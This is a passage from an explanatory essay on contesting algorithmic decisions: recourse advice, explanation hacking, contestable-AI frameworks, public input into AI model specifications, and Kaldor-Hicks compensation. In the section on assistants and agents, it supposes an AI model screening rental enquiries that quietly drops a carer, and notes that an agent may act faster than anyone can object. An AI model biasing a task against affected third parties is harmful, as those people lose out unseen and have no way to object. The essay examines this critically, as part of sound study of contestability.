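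König and colleagues illustrate the problem with the example of a company that uses a model to choose which software engineers to interview. The model favours applicants who have a master's degree and those who are active on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Studying for a degree makes someone a better engineer, but GitHub activity is only a sign of skill, and tools can generate it automatically.

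The researchers compared three kinds of advice: nearest counterfactuals, causal advice aimed at changing the decision, and causal advice aimed at improving the person's real qualifications. They tested each kind in several artificial settings and in one based on real data about first-year college grades. In each setting, people could change one feature that affected the outcome and one that only reflected it. The researchers then retrained the model on data that included people who had followed the advice. In the college setting, acceptance fell by nearly 80% among people who had followed a nearest counterfactual or causal advice aimed at the decision, but did not change among those who had followed advice aimed at improving their qualifications.

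König and colleagues had deliberately made the feature that merely reflected the outcome easier to change, which put methods that look only for the easiest way to change a decision at a disadvantage. But operators should expect such cases, since people can often make themselves look qualified with less effort than it takes to become qualified.

Real improvement can also backfire. In one example from König and colleagues, half of all applicants to a company have a degree, and 55% of these are qualified. The company invites anyone with at least a 50% chance of being qualified, so it invites everyone with a degree. Among applicants without a degree, it can tell from their GitHub activity who is qualified, and it rejects the rest. If the rejected applicants get degrees, only about 18% of them become qualified. Once they make up a fifth of the company's data, the qualified share of people with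 degrees falls to about 43%. The company's updated model then rejects everyone with a degree, including people who had one from the start.

König and colleagues recommend that operators give only advice that can improve a person's qualifications. This would prevent much wasted effort, but it requires the operator to know what causes the outcome, which it often won't.

### Do people do better with exact advice?

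Most of this research assumes that people benefit from hearing exactly what to change. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, tested this assumption in three online experiments, with 100, 100 and 102 participants in the analysis. Participants played careers advisers to students whom an employer had rejected for an internship. Each student had a rating of zero to five stars in each of four skills. Participants could choose up to four courses for the student to take over the next three semesters, and each course added one star.

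Participants had to get the student accepted as soon as possible, and they earned a larger bonus for succeeding faster. They read that the students were struggling to pay their rent and might have to drop out if they lost their homes. They also saw an explanation of the original rejection. This was sometimes a counterfactual, which gave a set of star ratings that would have got the student accepted, and sometimes a ranked list of the three skills that mattered most, similar to the reasons that many lenders already give for a credit score.

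The employer's model had no information about the course timetable. In some tasks, the student could complete the courses in the counterfactual within two semesters. In others, those courses took three, although a different combination would have succeeded in two. The table compares each kind of explanation with the ranked list, whose result is second in each pair.

| Explanation | Successful applications | Average semesters when the timetable conflicted with the advice |
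|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 78.5% and 77.2% | 2.90 and 2.47 |
| Bar chart of how much each skill mattered | 81.0% and 79.2% | 2.62 and 2.52 |
| Two counterfactuals | 88.1% and 72.3% | 2.95 and 2.36 |

A single counterfactual did not significantly improve the success rate, and when the timetable conflicted with it, students had to wait longer. Every successful plan took two or three semesters, so an average of 2.90 means that about nine in ten took three, compared with about half with the ranked list. Most participants followed the counterfactual closely, while those with the list paid more attention to timing. Offering two counterfactuals raised the success rate, but participants still tended to pick one of them even when both were slow.

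About three-quarters of participants in each experiment still preferred the more detailed explanation to the ranked list. An operator that chose explanations by asking people which they liked could therefore give them less helpful advice.

The participants had not been rejected themselves, and a student facing eviction might search harder for a faster route. The task was also artificial. When the timetable did fit the advice, a single counterfactual worked slightly faster than the list. Upadhyay and colleagues think that conflicts are more typical of real life, because no model can include everything that matters to a person. This seems right for loans. An applicant told she needs £8,000 more income may take on extra shifts that clash with childcare, when paying for some purchases differently might have been enough.

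### Planning a life around a decision

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, criticise recourse but also describe the moral case for it. One argument, from Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), is that people need to plan years ahead, and to do that they have to know with some confidence how the institutions that affect them will respond. An applicant who knows that £4,000 more in savings will get her a loan can decide whether to live somewhere cheaper for a year. If she learns that qualifying would take her six years, she can make plans that don't depend on the loan.

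This is a good argument for reliable advice, but a much weaker one for advice that may stop working when the lender retrains its model. An applicant who moved to a worse flat because of a false assurance would have been better off without the advice. The argument gives operators a reason to honour their advice, or at least to say how long it is likely to hold.

Another argument uses the capability approach, which judges how people are doing by what they are really able to do and be. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien proposed in 2022 that the same standard should determine whether advice is feasible. On that view, saving £4,000 isn't feasible for someone who can put aside only £50 a month, even if other applicants manage it. The standard makes recourse more valuable to those who receive it, but an honest lender would have to tell some applicants that it has no useful advice for them.

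### Steering people and hiding reasons

Advice on how to get a loan is also advice on how to live. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh give the example of telling someone to pay off debt by cutting "non-essential" spending, which might include church donations or family gatherings that matter a great deal to her. Advice to save for retirement may not account for the relatives she is supporting now. König and colleagues warn that operators could use recourse to steer people towards the operators' own goals. For example, a lender might advise applicants to open a savings account with it when paying off an overdraft would have raised their scores just as much.

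Giving people several options or asking about their preferences first would reduce this problem. But the operator would still choose the options, and participants in Upadhyay and colleagues' experiment rarely looked beyond the ones they were given.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh also object that recourse can shift responsibility from the operator to the applicant. They imagine a fire that spreads quickly through a block of flats because the developer used flammable materials that broke the safety rules. The landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that the fire wouldn't have spread if they had kept furniture and books away from the walls and installed several wall fountains. The tenants could follow this advice in their next flat, but it would be absurd as an explanation of the fire.

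The comparison is unfair to a lender that has done nothing wrong. It is reasonable to tell an applicant who can't afford a loan to save more, and Sullivan and Kasirzadeh accept that responsibility sometimes lies with the applicant. But a fair lender and an unfair one would give her the same sort of advice, so she can't tell from the advice alone which kind she is dealing with.

A model may have thousands of counterfactuals for one decision, so an unfair lender can pick the one that suits it. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh compare this practice, explanation hacking, to p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. Their example is a 65-year-old whose loan application fails mainly because he is close to retirement. He would have got the loan if he had been five to ten years younger, or if he had had $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income.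 Only the second explanation gives him something to do, so a program that searches for feasible advice will choose it. Even if the lender is honest, the applicant can go away thinking that his debt was the problem, when his age might have given him grounds for a legal challenge.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh want operators always to give the main reasons for a decision, and to offer any advice separately as a recommendation. They also want developers to commit in advance to a method for choosing counterfactuals, so that an auditor could check whether they had kept to it. They admit that they don't have a method for identifying the main reasons, and that counterfactuals may be the wrong tool for doing so. Still, the ranked list in Upadhyay and colleagues' experiments was a simple attempt to give the main reasons, and it led to about as many successful applications as a single counterfactual did.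 Giving honest reasons may therefore do people little practical harm, at least when the reasons concern things they can change. A student could improve any of the skills on the list by taking a course.

### Adapting to the lender's values

Even with an honest lender, a stable model and plenty of money to lend, the applicant has to do all the adapting, because the optimisation problem keeps the decision rule h fixed and searches only among actions the applicant could take. Karimi and colleagues acknowledge when they introduce the problem that the applicant has to make the effort unless the bank relaxes its policy. That may be fair if the policy is reasonable, but the former carers dispute the policy itself.

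Suppose the lender in the worked example also deducts 4 points for a gap in employment. A woman who left work for a time to care for someone has an income of 36 and savings of 7. Without the deduction she would score 25 and get the loan, but with it she scores 21. She cannot remove the gap, so the lender advises her to save another £4,000. The advice is accurate, and she may be glad to have it, but she needs £4,000 more in savings than a neighbour with the same income who never left work to care for anyone.

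Someone still caring for her mother could get worse advice. The lender might tell her to return to full-time work if its cost function rates that as easier than saving the money. If the lender asked about her circumstances first, she could mark the care as something she won't give up, but the lender might then have no advice to offer. Focusing on real improvement wouldn't help either, because the lender decides what counts as improvement, and it counts an unbroken work record.

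Recourse might even make the rule last longer. If 200 of the 400 former carers saved the extra money, the lender would refuse only half as many of them. It could cite the lower number as evidence that the rule was not much of an obstacle, although each of the 200 had needed extra savings to be approved.

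## Challenging the values themselves

The former carers would not need extra savings if the lender dropped the weight on unbroken employment. To press for that, they need four things. First, they must be able to read the rule, because they cannot object to a weight they don't know about. Second, one of them, or an organisation acting for them, needs standing, a recognised right to object even though the lender applied its rule correctly. Third, the objection must reach a body that can change the rule, not just a reviewer who must follow it. Fourth, that body needs a duty to answer, because otherwise it can ignore them.

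Publishing a rule is the easiest step, and some governments have done little more. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) cites a study describing Canada's register of federal AI systems as offering "visibility without contestability". It adds that New York City's rules on bias audits gave organisations a procedure to follow but left any remedy to other mechanisms. Amsterdam went further by consulting its Participation Council about Smart Check, but the city was still free to run the pilot.

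### Building a system that people can challenge

Kars Alfrink and co-authors drew on earlier research to design a framework for contestable AI, with five system features and six development practices. The table applies the features to the lender.

| Feature | Example | What it offers the carers |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards | A second system, outside the lender's control, checks each decision and refers disagreements to a person | Nothing, unless the second system uses a different standard |
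| Interactive control | An applicant adds to her file that she left work to look after her father | Some help, if staff may take it into account |
| Explanations | The lender explains why it thinks the weight on employment is justified, as well as how it affected her score | An argument they can answer |
| Requests for human review | A carers' charity asks for a review on behalf of several applicants | A way to act together, if reviewers can refer a rule for change |
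| Tools for scrutiny | Researchers can trace the lender's aims through to the rules in its model | Outsiders who can find and criticise the rule |

The practices start before anything is built, when developers assess the system's likely effects and decide who will be able to contest what. They then involve people with conflicting interests in choosing the data and the goals, and test the system with them before its release. After release, they monitor its effects on groups as well as individuals, and use appeals to improve it. Throughout, they teach staff and the people subject to its decisions about its limits, and let outside bodies inspect it, in confidence where necessary.

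Involving people with conflicting interests is the practice that matters most to the carers, because it could include them before the lender chooses a rule. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) links contestable AI to agonistic pluralism, a political ideal that treats conflict between opponents as a normal part of democracy. On this view, a single consultation isn't enough, and any settlement stays provisional.

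Alfrink and co-authors left testing the framework to later work. The Amsterdam hosts whom Yurrita and colleagues interviewed wanted several of the same things, but they were discussing a hypothetical decision. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) provides more direct evidence on whether the people affected can agree on a standard. It reports two studies in Montréal, in which 12 and then 28 people judged pictures of streets. Participants agreed more about some visible features than about whether a street was inclusive. Discussion in small groups brought their judgements closer on some criteria, but disagreement remained.

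Mushkani also worked with 30 community organisations for two years to collect 37,710 comparisons between images of public spaces, and used them to retrain an image generator. Residents then compared the new version with the original 2,100 times. They preferred the new version 700 times and the original 300 times, and were neutral the other 1,100 times. Mushkani takes the neutral answers as a sign that values were contested or the evidence was too thin to settle on one target. They could also mean that the two images were about equally good. Most judgements were undecided even after this long and careful process, and the stakes were lower than in a decision about a loan.

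### Testing a decision against an organisation's norms

A carer might have more success by showing that the rule conflicts with another of the lender's commitments. *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) proposes a formal dialogue for testing such arguments. The paper distinguishes explaining a decision from justifying it. A lender can explain a refusal by saying that it considered the applicant's age. To justify the refusal, it needs a policy that makes age relevant, such as a requirement that loans end before the borrower retires.

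The applicant and a representative of the organisation take turns. The representative begins by asserting the decision, and the applicant can dispute it by asserting the opposite, which in effect asks for a reason. In an example adapted from the paper, the lender replies that the applicant is over 18 and so can't have a youth loan. The applicant answers that unemployed people under 25 also qualify. The lender then points to his identity card, which gives his age as 26. Arguments range in strength from bare assertions, the weakest, to recorded facts, the strongest, although the applicant could still argue that the record was wrong. The dialogue ends when one side has no strong enough reply, and the decision stands if that side is the applicant.

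Dignum and colleagues would let people argue from facts, similar cases, norms and values, with arguments such as "The decision is not fair". But the organisation would have to define the permitted arguments strictly before a computer could help to arbitrate, and somebody would have to decide which norms are stronger.

If the lender has promised not to penalise customers for family responsibilities, a carer could argue that giving weight to continuous employment breaks that promise. The lender would then have to explain why the promise doesn't apply, and her complaint about values would be close to a complaint of error. Without such a promise, she could only call the rule unfair, and the lender could rank its own rule higher. Researchers have built a prototype arbitrator, but Dignum and colleagues accept that the approach still needs testing in practice.

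### Rulebooks, petitions and tiers of challenge

The proposals in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, by Gilad Abiri, would give the carers more to base their arguments on. An operator would publish a plain-language rulebook stating the system's purpose, its prohibited uses and the factors that usually matter. The operator would also log changes and give notice of important ones. Anyone who received a decision with serious consequences would get a short reason letter connecting the facts of their case to the factors in the rulebook and explaining how the operator had balanced competing values.

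People could also petition for an amendment, and the body responsible would have to respond. Abiri wants that body to be one the public already accepts as a rule-maker. For a government system, this could be a legislature or an agency, and for a private company, it could be a regulator that supervises an industry code. The carers might therefore petition a financial regulator instead of the lender.

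A public register would list appeals, their outcomes and any rule changes that followed. It would show that the carers' appeals kept failing for the same reason, which cannot be seen from the success rate alone.

Abiri warns that all this can become an empty ceremony. He cites a study in China in which putting a policy into legal form made people see it as more legitimate, even when the policy was online censorship, though signs of fair procedure had a larger effect. Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean the belief that power is exercised rightfully, which is closer to what Taebi calls social acceptance than to ethical acceptability. A well-written rulebook might make the carers more willing to put up with the rule without making the rule any fairer. To guard against this, Abiri argues that the public must be able to see decisions lead to remedies and policy changes.

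Mushkani's proposal for cities separates challenges into four tiers, which also work for a lender:

1. **Informal correction.** Somebody asks the operator to correct inaccurate documents or a misleading account of what the system does.
2. **Challenge to an output.** An applicant asks for a review of her own score and the data behind it.
3. **Challenge to a use.** Somebody objects that the lender has started using its loan model to choose employees, and asks for a pause.
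4. **Challenge to the system.** A group asks for an audit, a fresh decision on whether to authorise the system, or its withdrawal.

The carers need the last of these, which is open to people who can point to systematic harm. The lender's 400 refusals under one rule are systematic, but if the lender decides what counts as harm, it can reply that it made no mistake.

Mushkani would give such disputes a permanent forum. A city would keep a value register, which separates broadly agreed standards from those still contested, and a log of who disagreed and why. Panels of 12 to 18 people would meet every three months and could recommend that the city pause, revise or withdraw a system. A council committee would authorise the systems with the greatest impact, and an independent office would hear appeals. The panels would have more influence than a consultation, but much of their power would depend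 on elected politicians taking their advice. Mushkani illustrates the scheme with a worked example from Montréal's public works, not a trial.

### How organisations resist

Most people who challenge an AI system have no such procedure. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, studied what happens instead. They searched a database of AI incidents, two earlier academic collections and news coverage, and found 87 candidate cases. They kept 43 in which identifiable people had made specific demands of an identifiable organisation, stopping when further cases revealed no new patterns. One researcher coded all 43, two others each checked half, and the three resolved disagreements over 12 cases by finding more evidence.

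Individuals who challenged an AI system's values were mostly reacting to a loss of their own. Public-interest groups supported them, or acted for populations whose losses were too spread out for one person to pursue. Unions, professional associations and employees sometimes objected before any harm had occurred. Regulators also brought challenges where their formal powers fell short. For example, the facial recognition company Clearview AI largely avoided paying European fines by arguing that it was outside the regulators' jurisdiction.

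Challenges often began with one bad output and widened to the system's design, its purpose or the way an organisation had adopted it. Some people objected to the data centres behind AI. Organisations resisted in six ways:

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Deny responsibility | Air Canada called its chatbot "a separate legal entity" after it misled a customer |
| Deny or play down harm | An executive at NEDA, a US eating disorders charity, accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot |
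| Restrict challenges | Arkansas argued that people whose care it had cut must use its own appeals before going to court |
| Defend the algorithm | Boris Johnson, then UK prime minister, called the 2020 exam results "robust" |
| Keep information secret | Idaho claimed that its formula for Medicaid care budgets was a trade secret |
| Concede a little, or delay | Arkansas made exceptions for individual claimants but resisted a wider audit |

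Individual remedies can protect a rule from challenge, as the Arkansas concessions show. If the lender approved the ten carers who complained loudest, it could keep the rule for the other 390, who would have lost their most determined allies.

### What collective action adds

Groups can connect cases that look isolated, pay for lawyers and make inaction embarrassing. After five years of pressure from civil society, the Constitutional Court struck down the legal basis for a police data-analysis system in the German state of Hesse. Survivors of deepfake abuse and their supporters helped bring about the Take It Down Act, a US federal law.

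However, Pi and colleagues find that publicity can't make up for a lack of alternatives or means of enforcement. Google employees had helped end one military contract, but their protests against another, with the Israeli government, failed partly because the contract prevented Google from withdrawing its services. By contrast, four disputes ended within a year, including those over the English exam grades and Stanford University's algorithm for allocating COVID-19 vaccines. In all four, the harm was immediate, people could trace it to a particular decision, and the organisation had a cheap alternative.

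The Idaho dispute lasted much longer. When the state refused to reveal its formula, the claimants argued that this denied them a fair chance to contest their cuts. This argument won them a settlement in 2017 that required a new system, but the state had not fully introduced it by 2026, about 14 years after the dispute began. Pi and colleagues therefore advise campaigners to plan for enforcement as a separate stage, and to argue about fair procedure as well as technical flaws.

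By these standards, the carers have a fairly strong case. Each has a definite loss, one rule caused it, and the lender could accept proof of care instead of penalising the gap. But they lack visibility, because a rejected applicant has no way of finding the other 399. A public register or a carers' charity could help connect them.

The study can't show how often such campaigns succeed, because Pi and colleagues chose varied and well-documented cases. They probably missed many people who complained quietly and gave up, as well as organisations that quietly agreed to change.

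### Assistants and agents

The values of general-purpose assistants are harder to challenge. Suppose a letting agent asks an AI assistant to cut 200 enquiries about a flat down to ten, and the assistant leaves out a woman who mentioned that she cares for her mother. Nobody has formally refused her anything, so she gets no notice of a decision. She has no account with the assistant's developer, which knows nothing about her. The letting agent may not know why her enquiry ranked low.

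Her best option is to complain to the letting agent, who is the operator here and can review the enquiries. The Air Canada case offers some support for holding operators responsible, since the customer received compensation despite the airline's argument about its chatbot. But the woman knows only that nobody replied, while the Air Canada customer knew what the chatbot had told him and what it had cost him.

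Users are in a better position than she is. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, has two kinds of rules. Hard rules, such as those against helping to cause catastrophic harm, are fixed, but users can change defaults such as tone. A user who finds the assistant too blunt can tell it to be gentler, so some complaints about values can be settled quickly and without an appeal.

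The same flexibility can work against people affected by someone else's use. When instructions conflict, OpenAI's rules outrank developers' instructions, which outrank users'. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* describes a similar ranking for Anthropic's model Claude, with Anthropic first, then operators, then users. Neither ranking includes the woman looking for a flat. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the latest Model Spec lists "care" as a value, which includes attending to the circumstances of people affected. This may lead the assistant to treat her better, but it gives her no way to object if it doesn't.

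*Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can challenge a system in real time if it acts faster than people can react. An agent acting on its own might send 500 emails, or cancel a supplier's contract before the supplier knows that anyone is considering it. People therefore have to set limits beforehand or repair the damage afterwards. The Model Spec's guidance on side effects helps with repair because it favours reversible actions, but an operator also needs a record of what the agent did and a way for outsiders to reach somebody responsible.

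Moreira and colleagues also warn that individual complaints can miss systemic harm unless somebody combines them. This matters especially for assistants, because a slight bias against carers might harm each carer only slightly in any one conversation but recur in millions. Researchers could test for this by sending an assistant 1,000 pairs of invented enquiries that differ only in whether the writer mentions caring for someone. A consistent difference in the replies would be evidence of a pattern that no rejected tenant could see from their own case.

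Pressure on developers can also work when there is no single formal decision to appeal against. Public-interest groups coordinated several lawsuits over harm to teenagers who used Character.AI's chatbots. According to Pi and colleagues, the company restricted chats for under-18s after media and regulatory pressure, before the courts had resolved any of the cases. The alleged harm was grave and public, so a lesser and less visible harm, such as a slightly worse chance of renting a flat, may not attract the same pressure.

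### Can outsiders change the companies' documents?

If an assistant's values come from its developer, the most direct way to challenge them is to challenge the document that sets them out. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that people can understand and debate written principles much more easily than the opaque choices of paid raters. OpenAI likewise presents the Model Spec as a fixed point for criticism. People can use it to tell whether a behaviour they dislike is a fault or a policy, and so whether their complaint is about an error or about the values themselves.

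*Collective alignment* (2025) describes OpenAI's largest reported exercise in public input, held that year. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Their disagreements with the model were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

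Researchers and a reasoning model turned these disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI reviewed internally. The company adopted some, deferred others, and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. It was least willing to change the rules with the most authority. It didn't check the final proposals with participants, so it can't be sure the changes were what they wanted.

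An average agreement of 80% could mean that all 1,000 people agreed with four rankings in five, in which case each would find the model's values mostly acceptable. Or it could mean that 800 always agreed and 200 never did, and those 200 would have a serious complaint. The model that applied the Spec had also learned from data about human preferences, which may have raised its agreement with participants. OpenAI looked for preferences that the crowd shared and left disagreement among its members for future research. The exercise could therefore correct a policy that most people disliked, but it was poorly suited to finding a minority like the carers.

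Outsiders influenced the text but did not control it. OpenAI says that any employee can propose a change and that a broad group of internal stakeholders approves the final version. People outside the company can send feedback, which OpenAI says has led to many changes.

OpenAI published the latest version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version groups its guidance under five values and drops much of the detailed advice on style. Broad values may well guide a capable model better, but they give critics fewer specifics to challenge. OpenAI itself argued in March that if the only rule were "be helpful and safe", people would have no way to debate where the limits should be.

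In 2023, Anthropic let members of the public suggest and vote on principles for a model. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that a model trained on these principles showed less social bias than one trained on the company's standard principles. According to *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026), another version of the essay on Claude's ranking of instructions, the public's principles put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility.

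Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), not the public, wrote the current January version of *Claude's Constitution*. Several Claude models contributed to it, and external reviewers gave feedback. Anthropic treats the document as the final authority on its vision for Claude. The company has waived its copyright, so anyone may copy and rewrite the text, but doing so doesn't change Claude. Lawfare has left open whether outside examiners will get any real authority to amend the constitution.

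The survey concludes that efforts to make alignment democratic "do not seem to have been meaningfully adopted". That is fair about who has control, but it understates outsiders' influence a little, since OpenAI did revise its text. Both companies publish their values and accept comments, but neither appears to have given outsiders a vote on the final text or promised to answer their objections.

There are reasons to let the developer make the final decision. Participants in OpenAI's exercise judged single answers, while the company had to consider risks they couldn't see, such as mass political manipulation. A developer can also correct a dangerous rule without waiting for a public vote. But these reasons support a veto over unsafe changes much more strongly than company control over everything else. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* objects that serious and thoughtful drafting doesn't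 confer democratic authority.

*Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that publicly run models have a constitution that people repeatedly draft, test, criticise and revise. The public would then have a better claim to have written the rules, though citizens would still disagree about what the rules should be.

### Capture, endless dispute and outvoted minorities

Letting people challenge rules favours those who are good at it. A trade association can pay someone to attend every meeting and draft every petition, while a carer may not be able to leave the house for an evening. Mushkani acknowledges that organised interests could capture the panels, and proposes term limits, conflict-of-interest rules, independent facilitators, and payment and childcare for members.

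Choosing members by lot would reduce capture but could leave the carers out. They are 4% of the lender's 10,000 applicants, so a panel of 15 chosen purely at random would have a 54% chance of including none of them. Mushkani's panels would instead sample from different groups and reserve a few seats for people with a particular stake. That works if somebody already knows that carers lose out. Organised groups are often the ones who find this out, so excluding them would be a mistake. A carers' charity could have the right to put a complaint on the agenda but no vote on the outcome.

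Challenges to a lender's rules need some limits, because a lender can't price loans sensibly if its rules may change every week, and borrowers also need to plan. Agonistic pluralism offers little help in setting those limits, because it holds that permanent disagreement is healthy. But a rule can be provisional without being open to challenge every day. Abiri suggests scheduled periods for amendments. The lender could review its rules once a year, or sooner if new evidence of serious harm emerged. It could also refuse to rehear an objection it had already answered unless something had changed.

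Shutting people out may not reduce disputes either. Experts interviewed by Schmude and colleagues thought that excessive challenges and attempts to game a system came from people trying to gain control over decisions, especially when they felt the system didn't represent their values. If that is right, one open argument about the employment rule could replace many hopeless appeals. And in Idaho, the delay since 2017 has come from the state's failure to carry out a settlement.

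The hardest problem is that people can get a full hearing and still lose. If the lender's 7,000 borrowers and 400 carers voted on the rule, and everyone voted for their own financial interest, the carers would lose with about 5% of the votes. More discussion might persuade some borrowers to give up £50, but it can't guarantee that.

Moreira and colleagues propose a measure that would at least make such a loss visible. Their formula for a system's contestability includes the success rate of the stakeholder who succeeds least often. At the lender, 70% of justified appeals by wrongly refused applicants succeed, but no appeal by a carer does, so this part of the score would be zero. Always aiming for a high score would be a mistake, however, because people who never repay their debts might also rightly lose every challenge.

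Some minorities who lose out have a claim that no majority should be able to vote away, which is why laws against discrimination limit what operators may decide. The carers may not have such a claim. A fairly chosen panel could listen to them, weigh their loss against the borrowers' savings and keep the rule for good reasons, but each carer would still have to borrow elsewhere and pay £500 more.

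## Kaldor-Hicks compensation and the case for leaving losers unpaid

If a panel keeps the lender's employment rule, it will probably reason that the borrowers gain more than the carers lose. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks made that reasoning precise. They proposed judging a change by whether the people who gain from it could compensate the people who lose, and treated whether anyone should actually pay as a separate question.

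### The problem in 1939

Almost every economic policy benefits some people at the expense of others. An economist who claims that a policy does more good than harm seems to have to compare one person's satisfaction with another's, and nobody knows how to measure either. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, likened this to taking a temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles. Combining the readings requires giving each one a weight, and Hicks saw no reason to prefer any set of weights, including equal ones.

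Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846 helped people who bought bread and cost landowners money. According to the encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics*, Roy Harrod argued in 1938 that the community's gain exceeded the landlords' loss only if everyone affected counted equally. Lionel Robbins thought this assumption was unwarranted, and Kaldor replied that economists didn't need it.

One way to avoid comparing one person's gain with another's loss is to approve only Pareto improvements, which make at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Everyone should be willing to accept such a change, but very few policies qualify because, as Hicks observed, any change in prices helps people on one side of the market and hurts those on the other. Kaldor and Hicks therefore relaxed the requirement. A Kaldor-Hicks improvement is a change whose gainers could fully compensate the losers and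 still be better off, whether or not they actually pay. Repeal of the Corn Laws passed this test if everyone else could have covered the landlords' losses and still been better off. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* quotes Kaldor's view that whether the landlords should get the money was "a political question", on which economists had no special authority.

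Vilfredo Pareto, after whom economists named the stricter test, had argued in 1894 that compensation should count in economic policy only if somebody pays it (Kemp and Pezanis-Christou, 1999). Hicks was also uneasy about unpaid losses. He wrote that progress had "accumulated a roll of victims" and advised economists to consider every reform together with some scheme for compensating the people it harmed.

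But Hicks denied that compensation was always due. He thought some losers might not deserve much consideration, and others might have suffered only from a risk they should have allowed for. It would be hard to say that the carers should have allowed for this risk, since they left work before they applied for a loan and probably had no idea that this lender would count it against them.

### A change in an assistant's values

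Suppose an assistant has 1,000 users, and its developer retrains it to give direct answers and leave out most of its caveats. The change is worth £10 each to the 900 users who like direct answers. The other 100 relied on the caveats and lose £60 each, perhaps because they now have to pay for advice elsewhere.

900 × £10 = £9,000 gained

100 × £60 = £6,000 lost

This change is a Kaldor-Hicks improvement because the gains exceed the losses by £3,000, but it is not a Pareto improvement because 100 people are worse off. The 900 could compensate the losers in full by contributing £6.67 each (£6,000/900), and each would still be £3.33 better off. If they actually paid, the change would also be a Pareto improvement.

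The figures so far leave out the cost of finding the 100 losers, checking what they had lost and sending them the money. If that cost more than £3,000, the gains could no longer cover both the losses and the expense, and somebody would end up worse off. That is £30 per loser, or £3 per user if the developer has to question all 1,000 users to find the losers. False claims could use up the same £3,000. If 50 of the people who gained also claimed £60, the developer would need £9,000 for compensation, and each of the 900 who gained would have to contribute the full £10, so the honest ones would gain nothing.

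Zerbe and Scott, in *(Almost) Everybody Wins*, think that identifying and paying losers would cost more than the net benefit of most public projects. If so, making the payment that is supposed to justify a change would often use up the gain. Hicks anticipated some of this. He wanted economists to count any loss of efficiency that compensation would cause, and expected that they would then have to reject many reforms with small gains. If paying the 100 users would cost £4,000, the new assistant fails Hicks's test but passes the usual one, which leaves out that cost because no payment is made.

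The test also compares only the two versions somebody chose. Suppose the developer could spend £1,000 to add a setting that let users keep the caveats. The 900 would still gain £9,000, the 100 would lose nothing, and the net gain would be £8,000 instead of £3,000. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that the developer has made reasonable efforts to avoid the loss.

### When a change and its reversal both pass

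In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky found a logical flaw in the test. Suppose Adam and Eve share two goods, A and B, where (2,0) means two units of A and none of B. The table shows what each has in two situations, x and y, and what each would have after a payment.

| Situation | Adam | Eve |
|---|---|---|
| x | (2,0) | (0,1) |
| y | (1,0) | (0,2) |
| y, after Eve gives Adam one B | (1,1) | (0,1) |
| x, after Adam gives Eve one A | (1,0) | (1,1) |

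Adam and Eve both like variety, so Adam prefers (1,1) to (2,0) and Eve prefers (1,1) to (0,2). If they move from x to y, Adam loses and Eve gains. Eve could then give Adam one unit of B, which would leave him with (1,1), better than what he had in x, and leave her with exactly what she had in x. If she gave him slightly less, they could both be better off than in x, so the move passes the Kaldor-Hicks test.

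Now suppose that they start in y and move to x. Adam gains and Eve loses. Adam could give Eve one unit of A. She would then have (1,1), which is better than what she had in y, and he would have what he had in y. So the move back also passes the test, and anyone who followed the test would keep switching between x and y forever. In this simple version, Adam and Eve might do better by trading with each other. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law explains that Scitovsky's own example produces the same reversal even though no trade in either situation would benefit both people.

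To fix this, Scitovsky required that a move pass the Kaldor-Hicks test and that the reverse move fail it. Under this rule, neither x nor y counts as better than the other. Paul Samuelson argued in 1950 that this was not enough, because the result still depends on how people share the goods. Suppose z has the same total amounts of goods as y but divides them differently between Adam and Eve. A move from x to z can pass Scitovsky's test when a move from x to y does not, even though redistribution could turn y into z.

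Samuelson wanted to compare everything that each situation makes possible. Redistributing the goods available in x would produce many combinations of wellbeing for Adam and Eve. On a graph with Adam's wellbeing on one axis and Eve's on the other, the outermost combinations form the utility frontier of x. On Samuelson's test, y is better than x only if y's whole frontier lies outside x's. A situation with two units of each good would pass against both x and y, since Adam and Eve could divide the goods as they would in either and have some left over. But the frontiers of x and y cross, so the test can't rank them. Presumably it couldn't rank the options in many real choices either.

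Lozada (2021), in an early draft, proves that a move to a larger total can pass Kaldor's test even when it makes everyone worse off. The proof uses Takashi Hayashi's definition of the test, which doesn't require anyone to gain before redistribution. Suppose Adam and Eve each have one unit of good A and one of good B, and a change leaves Adam with three units of A and Eve with two of B. There is now more A and just as much B, so redistributing the goods could improve on the original allocation. Without redistribution, both are worse off if they dislike having only one good.

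### Boadway's result

The usual way to apply the test is to express each person's gain or loss in money and add them up. Hemel (2024), in *Wealth, Schmealth*, explains that US federal agencies have traditionally used the sum of compensating variations. A person's compensating variation is the amount she would have to pay after the change to be exactly as well off as before. It is £10 for a user who likes the more direct assistant and −£60 for one who misses the caveats.

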